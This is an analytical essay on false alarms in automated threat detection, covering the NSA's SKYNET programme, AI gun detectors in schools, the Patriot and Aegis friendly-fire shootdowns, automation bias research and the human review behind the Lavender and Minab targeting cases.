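The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) describes a leaked 2012 presentation about the programme, SKYNET, which used data such as phone calls, location and travel to estimate the probability that people in Pakistan were terrorists. SKYNET drew on the phone records of about 55 million people. According to the slides, the false positive rate was 0.008 percent in certain instances, but some of the NSA's tests had a rate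 of 0.18 percent. Best Practice AI's entry on the programme lists the lower rate with a miss rate of 50 percent.

Across 55 million people, a false positive rate of 0.008 percent would flag about 4,400 harmless people, and a rate of 0.18 percent would flag about 99,000. The share of flagged people who are terrorists depends on how many of the 55 million were terrorists, which is unknown. If there were 2,000 and SKYNET caught half of them, that share would be about 19 percent at the lower rate and about 1 percent at the higher.

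Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued against the programme in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), recalling a former NSA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected to how the model was tested. According to Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, the usual practice is to hold some records out of training and test the model on those. Otherwise a model can do well by memorising its examples, and Ball called the NSA's assessment "ridiculously optimistic". If he is right, even the figure of 99,000 may be too low. Boing Boing (2016) reports that Ball also said the model would overlook any terrorist unlike those in its training data.

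SKYNET also flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. A maker could have predicted this kind of error without statistics, since journalists who cover militants travel to the same places as the militants.

There is less to say in SKYNET's defence, and most of it is indirect. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) shares the criticism but reports that many people were reluctant to believe that nobody at the NSA had noticed such a basic error. The slides called the method "analytic triage", which suggests it was a way of choosing whom to examine further. SKYNET could be useful for that purpose. If there were 2,000 terrorists, about one in five people on the analysts' list would be a terrorist at the lower error rate, compared with one in 27,500 in the phone records.

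The death toll also makes it unlikely that every flag led to a strike. Privacy International puts the number of people killed by drone strikes since 2004 at 2,500 to 4,000, far below 99,000 and slightly below even 4,400. If the NSA ever ran the program on all 55 million people, something must have removed most of the names. This does not show that the people killed were terrorists, and Mic notes that it is unknown whether a person checked the results or the names went straight onto lists of drone targets. The numbers in the slides could justify a closer look at someone but come nowhere near justifying killing him, since a precision of 19 percent would mean about four innocent deaths for every terrorist killed.

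### A crisp packet and a clarinet

School gun detectors involve the same choice, though each mistake does less harm. After a reviewer at Omnilert forwarded the image of Taki Allen's crisp packet at Kenwood in October 2025, the company's spokesman told The Banner that even in hindsight it looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. The company has not released it, citing its privacy policy.

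Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended, which is fair up to the moment when safety staff cancelled the alert. A detector that feeds human reviewers can have a low threshold, because checking a false alarm takes them only a few seconds. But 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and after the principal passed it on, armed officers responded to a score suited to prompting a quick look at a picture. Fewer than 1 percent of the district's alerts called for the police, so sending officers to every one would make sense only if missing a real case were at least 99 times as bad as a needless armed response. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), Omnilert apologised and said that what the students went through "should not have happened", but it placed the fault after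 the cancellation, on the grounds that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled.

The second case was a lockdown at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, which WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) dates to 9 December 2025. A detector made by another company, ZeroEyes, had flagged a student in camouflage who was holding a clarinet like a rifle. He had dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for the school's dress-up day. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that a police officer searched the classrooms before finding him in the band room, where students were hiding. ZeroEyes employs reviewers with military or police experience to check each alert before it goes out, and they approved this one.

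Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error. He said that school and police officials want an alert even if they have "a fraction of a doubt". He was unusually open about treating a missed weapon as worse than a false alert. That position is defensible, since a school shooting is vastly worse than a lockdown and ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. But without the number of false alerts in the same period, nobody can work out how often its alerts are right.

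The ratio also leaves out some of the harm false alarms do. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told The Washington Post that false reports can lead to dangerous encounters with armed police and to alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously. If fatigue makes staff ignore an alert about a real gun, a threshold set low to avoid missing guns will cause some to be missed. The officials whose preferences Alaimo described are also not the people police will search. At Lawton Chiles, the principal wrote to parents asking them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

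Omnilert's software missed a gun in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, aged 16, at Antioch High School in Nashville. The Washington Post, citing CNN, reports that the gunman was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon. A lower threshold might not have helped, because it applies only to the images the cameras capture. Matthews reports that a student injured in the attack is suing Omnilert and alleges that the company did not adequately disclose its system's limits on distance, lighting, camera placement and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on the claim.

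### Counting false alarms before release

A maker can estimate a gun detector's false positive rate by running it on a few weeks of ordinary footage from the schools that will use it and counting the alerts, since practically all of them will be false. She needs staged tests with real or replica weapons to estimate the miss rate, at the distances and in the lighting in which the cameras will have to work.

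The strength of a test result depends on the number of trials. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because a system with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors. To support a claim like the NSA's false-positive rate of 0.008 percent, a maker would need to test the system on about 37,500 harmless people without flagging any of them. Known threats are harder to find, so tests include fewer of them. A system that catches all ten known threats in a test may still miss up to about 26 percent of threats in use.

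She also has to count the right thing. Suppose software checks one frame a second from each of 7,000 school cameras for eight hours a day. That is about 200 million frames a day, so a false positive rate of one in a million would still produce about 200 flagged frames, though many would show the same object. Customers may also define a false positive differently. Charles County's safety director told The Banner that his district had had no false positives with Omnilert, but he also described contacting the parents of flagged children who had been playing with toy weapons. He apparently doesn't count those alerts as false positives, though the parents might.

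The estimate will be reliable only if the test resembles real use. Footage from September contains no Christmas costumes, and a test in a well-lit corridor is a poor guide to performance in a car park at dusk. The base rate needs the same care. For guns in schools it is tiny, as suggested by the Evolv scanners in Baltimore, which found no guns in a year.

A maker who estimates the false-alarm rate honestly can foresee harm with near certainty. If she expects an average of four needless armed responses a year, and they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 98 percent. She cannot predict which students will be affected, but she can decide before release whether four a year is too many and, if so, raise the threshold or refuse to sell the system.

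## Air-defence systems that misidentified aircraft without any learning software

Engineers wrote by hand the rules for the air-defence systems that shot down an airliner in 1988 and two coalition warplanes in 2003. These systems had no goals of their own and, unlike SKYNET and Chicago's list, did not use statistical models fitted to past records, so training data cannot explain their mistakes. They shot down harmless aircraft because the aircraft met a written description of a threat, or because a crew under pressure believed they did.

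### From radar echoes to a threat label

An air-defence computer combines successive radar echoes into a numbered track, its estimate of one object's path. It calculates the object's speed, height and course from the echoes. It also sends the aircraft a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and records the transponder's reply. In the US Army's Patriot missile system, the computer then classifies the track by fixed rules and, as MIT Technology Review describes, shows the crew its conclusion as an icon on a screen. The US Navy's Aegis system gathers and displays the same kinds of data but leaves the crew to judge the type of aircraft.

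Any of these inputs can mislead. Speed distinguishes a missile from an airliner much better than it distinguishes an airliner from a fighter. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400. Height is useful when an airliner is cruising, but every airliner flies low near an airport. An aircraft heading straight for a ship may be attacking it or following an air route that passes over it. Eighteen commercial routes crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988 and covered at least half its navigable water. Iraqi warplanes had also used such routes on their way to attack shipping, so an aircraft inside one could still be hostile.

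A correct IFF reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A reply in Mode 3, which airliners use, proves little, because military aircraft can send it too. Silence is also weak evidence, since transponders fail and crews forget to load codes. Suppose enemy missiles never reply and one friendly flight in 200 fails to. Silence is then 200 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. But if there are 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, about 20 of them will be silent, and only one silent track in 21 will be a missile. A rule that also looks for a fast descent towards the battery will rule out most of those 20, but not an aircraft whose route home passes over the battery.

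### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado (serial number ZG710), killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. The Patriot battery was there mainly to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

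The board of inquiry traced the misidentification to Patriot's classification criteria (UK Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Patriot's programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. Like a low threshold, such broad criteria make false alarms more likely. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

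A reply to the IFF query would still have saved the Tornado. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. These poor communications may explain the missing codes, and they also meant that the crew could not see the wider airspace.

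The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early, trust the system and recognise generic threats, but not to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, which the board also criticised for failing to prevent such a mistake.

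Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery, hurting no one. In early April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all made the same mistake, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites a possible explanation, which is that when neighbouring Patriot radars follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce "ghost tracks" that look like the paths of missiles. If that happened here, the second battery's reading did little to confirm the first, because the same interference caused both.

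A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. But two of its 11 engagements (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft, a share the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. (Ding also counts the F-16 incident, which makes it three in 12.) This was the base-rate problem described in the previous section, since friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

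The task force concluded that Patriot's operating methods, displays and software were a poor match for such a war. The system's largely automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack, in which most fast objects approaching a battery would be missiles.

### Iran Air 655: what Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare what the Aegis system recorded with what the crew reported or remembered.

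| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 to 450 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Position | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from the centre line | Off the usual line and apparently turning to attack |

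The flight took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor then selected the track to query its transponder. His equipment picked up replies from a particular area, which he had to move by hand as the aircraft flew on, but he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the military reply he saw may have come from an aircraft parked on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and several others accepted this, although the main computer never attached the military code to the flight.

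The mistake about height is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show height. A smaller readout could, but according to an engineering journal that Ding quotes, operators had to compare successive figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's team thought that the operator who reported a descent might have read out the distance as the height, or unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's actual height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the plane fell towards the sea.

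A later explanation for the misidentification is the computer's numbering of tracks. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, and the system then switched it to 4131, the number that another ship, USS Sides, was using for it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was correct, but by then 4474 was the number of a US Navy jet. Fogarty's team had ruled out a mix-up between tracks. Yet their timeline records that, about two minutes before the launch, an operator selected 4474 and saw an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. This shows that the number had been reassigned before the captain fired, but it does not prove that he received a report on the wrong aircraft.

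Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied in his endorsement that the false F-14 report was not critical, because without it the track would have remained an assumed enemy and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, much of the harm came from the default label. The airliner was presumed hostile unless its pilot showed otherwise, and the main way to do so was to answer the radio. The ship sent nine warnings, five of them on a military frequency. The investigators thought that the pilot, busy with take-off and two control centres, was probably not monitoring the civilian frequency, and they found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

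The crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also saw the flight climbing, and its captain judged it harmless. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had better information. On Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

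### Two later accidents still in dispute

In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a computer fault, but the defence ministry's inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. People often cite the case in debates about autonomous weapons, but if the inquiry was right, the gun had not classified anyone as a threat. People still dispute what part, if any, the computer played and who was responsible for the fault.

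On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours before and was expecting a counter-attack. Iranian investigators said that the unit had moved its launcher without realigning it, so its display showed the airliner coming from the wrong direction, and that an operator fired without permission after failing to reach his commanders. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, has called this account incomplete. In 2021 an Ontario court found that the shootdown was probably intentional.

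### What people had written down beforehand

The Patriot failures were the best documented. The Defense Science Board said Mode 4's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises, and the board was still puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, says operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected this nor included it in operators' training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

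Ding attributes the inaction to how the Army bought the system. Patriot's main contractor, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers settle the requirements first, then design, build and test, so soldiers try the system only once changes are expensive. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades studying Patriot, recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. A team from the Army laboratory called part of the problem "undisciplined automation", which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* defines as automating functions without regard for the effect on the people who must work with them.

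In an earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran stopped a battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to Ding, specialists knew of the error and had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they wrongly doubted that soldiers would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

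Other parts of the 2003 accidents were probably new to those involved. The RAF board learned only during its investigation that the Tornado's cockpit might not show certain power failures. It recommended more research into how the transponder could fail, and the commander who reviewed its findings added that the cockpit warning should cover every type of failure. Ding thinks the suspected ghost tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown were relatively hard to predict.

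Before Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the Navy had recognised in writing that its ships might endanger civilian aircraft. A notice to pilots in September 1987 warned that aircraft which did not answer American ships could be at risk. The notice made pilots responsible for avoiding the danger and changed nothing on the ships' displays. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways flight near Dubai nearly hit another airliner after obeying USS Halyburton's order to turn. Dubai's controllers protested, and the US embassy apologised. The regional command sent its ships the airline timetable on 28 June, and Vincennes had it on board, but Iran Air 655 left 27 minutes late, so the timetable was a poor guide to when it would pass.

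RCA, the company that developed Aegis, may also have been warned about the displays. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer, told Ding in 2023 that in the 1970s he had argued heatedly for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers objected that the screen had little space, that operators already had too much information and that the radar might not measure the change reliably. His supervisor added that the Navy had never asked for one. The managers' three objections were real engineering reasons, and Ding's only evidence for the dispute is this interview, given more than 40 years later. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, had better-documented doubts about Aegis. Its staff found that crews in the sea trials could often work out when and from where a simulated attack would come. The office gathered this evidence before the shootdown but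 published it three weeks afterwards.

Only hours before Iran shot down Flight 752, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American operators from Iranian airspace, citing the risk of misidentification. The ban did not apply to the Ukrainian airline, and Iran left its airspace open. It is unclear whether anyone had warned in writing of the fault at Lohatla.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

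The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will produce accidents however careful people are. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody fully sees, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. In Ding's summary, tight coupling requires central control because trouble spreads fast, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the system and can improvise. No organisation can fully provide both. Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents". A near miss in 1979 fits his theory: training data entered the US missile-warning computers just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed, and American forces began to respond to a Soviet attack that did not exist.

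Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" reply that some groups run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Their examples include the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. They attribute the safety record to habits such as studying small failures, deferring to whoever knows most, and letting experienced staff depart from procedure in an emergency.

The loss of the Tornado supports Perrow's theory to some extent. A hidden electrical fault, a set of missing codes and a delayed shipment of radios came together within about a minute, and no designer could have listed that combination in advance. But a designer could easily have listed the scenario of a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder flying towards the battery, and testers had recorded most of it. The theory explains why nobody could foresee this particular accident, but it does not show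 that the makers could not foresee this kind of error. It also does not predict how often such accidents will happen, which a maker needs to know before deciding whether to release a system.

The theory that good organisation can prevent accidents also has some support. Two ships tracked the same airliner, and only one captain took it for an attacker. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. But the theory has a hard time explaining Vincennes, which held the highest readiness ratings for personnel and training. Its captain deferred to his most trusted air-warfare officer, who relied on junior operators and did not check the readout in front of him. The officer later said he "had no reason to doubt them". Deferring to experts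 is one of the habits that is supposed to prevent accidents, but on Vincennes it let a false report reach the captain. Much of the theory's evidence also comes from work such as non-combat flying, where safety does not compete with the need to shoot first.

Ding thinks both theories start too late, because the important decisions are made years before a crew first switches the system on. The record of ignored test results supports him on Patriot. He has weaker evidence that closer contact between programmers and users prevents accidents. It comes mainly from the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers fixed an overload within 12 hours by working directly with its users. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a mistake there would have had different consequences, such as an aircraft taking off without a tanker to refuel it. He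 also chose only accidents and one success, so his cases cannot show how many systems built by the older method have worked safely.

Makers who cannot foresee every sequence of failures can still fix faults that many sequences share. After Iran Air 655, Fogarty's team recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. After 2003, the Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and for more operator control. More operator control also adds risk, because a crew that stops to question each label may be too slow against a volley of missiles. The board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, in which case neither the quick setting nor the cautious one would be safe.

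## What a human approver adds, and when the check fails

Militaries and vendors often answer worries about machine error by pointing to the person who must approve each decision. That check can work, as it did at Kenwood, where safety officials looked at the picture of Taki Allen's hand and cancelled the alert within two minutes. But on 28 February 2026, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, after several people had reviewed the target.

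### What an approver needs

A human approver can catch a system's error only if she has information the system did not give her, time to use it, the authority to say no, and some reason to suspect a mistake.

Independent information matters most, because time and authority are of little use to someone who sees only what the system saw. If five people review a target and each independently misses one error in five, all five will miss the same error only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But if all five rely only on the same wrong database entry, they will miss the error every time, and adding reviewers who rely on that entry won't help. The Patriot batteries of 2003 may have had this problem, if interference between their radars gave both the same false track.

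At Kenwood, the officials could cancel the alert but could not stop the principal from passing it on. An approver also has to be able to refuse without too much trouble. If approving takes one click while refusing means writing a justification and holding up an operation, she will probably refuse less often than she should. The system's maker creates part of that imbalance by deciding what each button requires.

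An approver has the least reason to doubt a recommendation when the system is usually right. If 99 percent of its recommendations are sound, an approver who accepts everything will be right 99 percent of the time, and she will learn to keep accepting. She may also never find out which approvals were mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, makes this point in an interview with O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and he is less concerned with whether a human or a machine decides.

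### Seconds per decision

The time available for each target depends on the number of targets and the number of people:

time per target = (reviewers × working time of each) / (targets × reviews per target)

According to Hindustan Times, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift, without breaks, would have 43 seconds for each. The planners started earlier, though. If they had three such shifts, one officer would have about two minutes per target, and ten officers splitting the list would have about 22 minutes per target. Checking every target independently for half an hour in a single day would take about 42 people working 12-hour shifts.

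If a commander or lawyer must sign off on every target, adding analysts to prepare the files does not give him more time. He still has 43 seconds for each target, so he has to rely on the analysts' work.

A high volume of targets also weakens the check in other ways. With 43 seconds per target, an approver cannot open a second database or ask a colleague who knows the town. Refusals also create more work as volume grows. If each one takes an extra half hour, rejecting 5 percent of 1,000 targets adds 25 hours. And after several hundred sound targets in a row, she has little reason to expect the next to be different.

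Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators in such a campaign have "exceedingly small" windows to review targets, and that mistakes will follow. The pace in Iran slowed after the first day. The total reached 13,000 targets after a month, an average of about 430 a day, which would still give a single approver only 100 seconds per target.

### Automation bias in experiments

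Even an approver with enough time to check a machine's output may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka established the idea of automation bias in the 1990s with studies of cockpit automation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and showed them an automated engine-fire warning that no other instrument confirmed. Every pilot who faced the false warning shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there, much as sailors on USS Vincennes remembered an airliner descending when it was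 climbing.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only gauges, which were always accurate. Others had the same gauges and an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students with only gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges in front of them showed it was wrong.

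Expertise helps people catch a system's errors, but not enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. These gaps include the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm.

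In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a situation closer to the military case. Volunteers saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to roughly 50 percent. The volunteers were not soldiers and knew that nobody would die, though the researchers had asked them to treat the decisions as real.

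People do not always defer to an algorithm. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. An operator who has taken a short training course could therefore be more trusting than one who has had no training.

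*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, reviews 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the system, but adding a person to a system that was already better tended to make the result worse. An approver is therefore most likely to help if she knows something the system doesn't.

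Real accidents are harder to classify than experiments. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) calls automation bias a primary cause of the Vincennes shootdown and writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon. The Navy's data tapes do not support the claim about Aegis, since the false F-14 label came from the crew. Vincennes is better evidence of confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting facts to fit what one already believes. The Patriot crews are a clearer case of automation bias, because the Army had trained them to trust a computer that was wrong.

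### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, a news outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the magazine reported, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

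According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found it was about 90 percent accurate. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. By the officers' account, the army had measured the error rate and chosen a check that could hardly reduce it. Checking for a male voice would remove women, but not a man who shared a militant's name or now used a militant's former phone, and the officers said that both kinds of error occurred.

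The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

Later reporting has supported parts of the magazine's account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that looked for people resembling known members of Hamas. He said the unit had used it in 2021 and stressed that people made the decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that such prediction takes place. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, a number that +972's sources had also given. The military acknowledged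 that its rules had changed but said it followed the law. The figures of 20 seconds and 90 percent still come only from anonymous officers, and no outside investigator has published an examination of the software.

### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike, so most of what is known about the targeting comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. In October 2026, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to withhold the findings until after the elections. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was ongoing. O'Connor reported that the findings were still unreleased by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

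Sources differ on the death toll, but the later counts are close. By October, Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. In April, the Minab prosecutor had announced 156 deaths, down from an earlier count of 168. His total includes 26 teachers, a six-month-old fetus and 120 students. He counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the students, although many accounts describe the school as a girls' school. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175 in March, before the identification work was finished.

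The missiles went where the military had aimed them. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the weapons were accurate and guided, and that a guidance failure did not explain why they hit the area. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

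The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising Bloomberg, reports that commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by about 2017. Images from the following year showed bright paint, a football field and markings for children's games. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

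A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them. The analyst's software had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry, which still listed it as an Iranian military facility.

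Reports of what the planners saw in 2026 are not quite consistent. The New York Times reported that they used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, but its walls and football field were already there around 2019. Perhaps the images were somewhat older or lacked detail, or perhaps the people looking at them did not recognise a school. The unpublished inquiry may have the answer, which matters for deciding whether reviewers need newer images or different training.

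Officials told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. The staff used the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs to help choose and rank targets. Maven included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its technology. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing target lists, which used to take staff hours, now mostly took minutes.

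No public evidence shows that Maven chose the school by itself. According to the officials, the old entry went into Maven, which helped to rank the site among the targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high at every stage. These reviewers resemble the five who all read the same wrong record.

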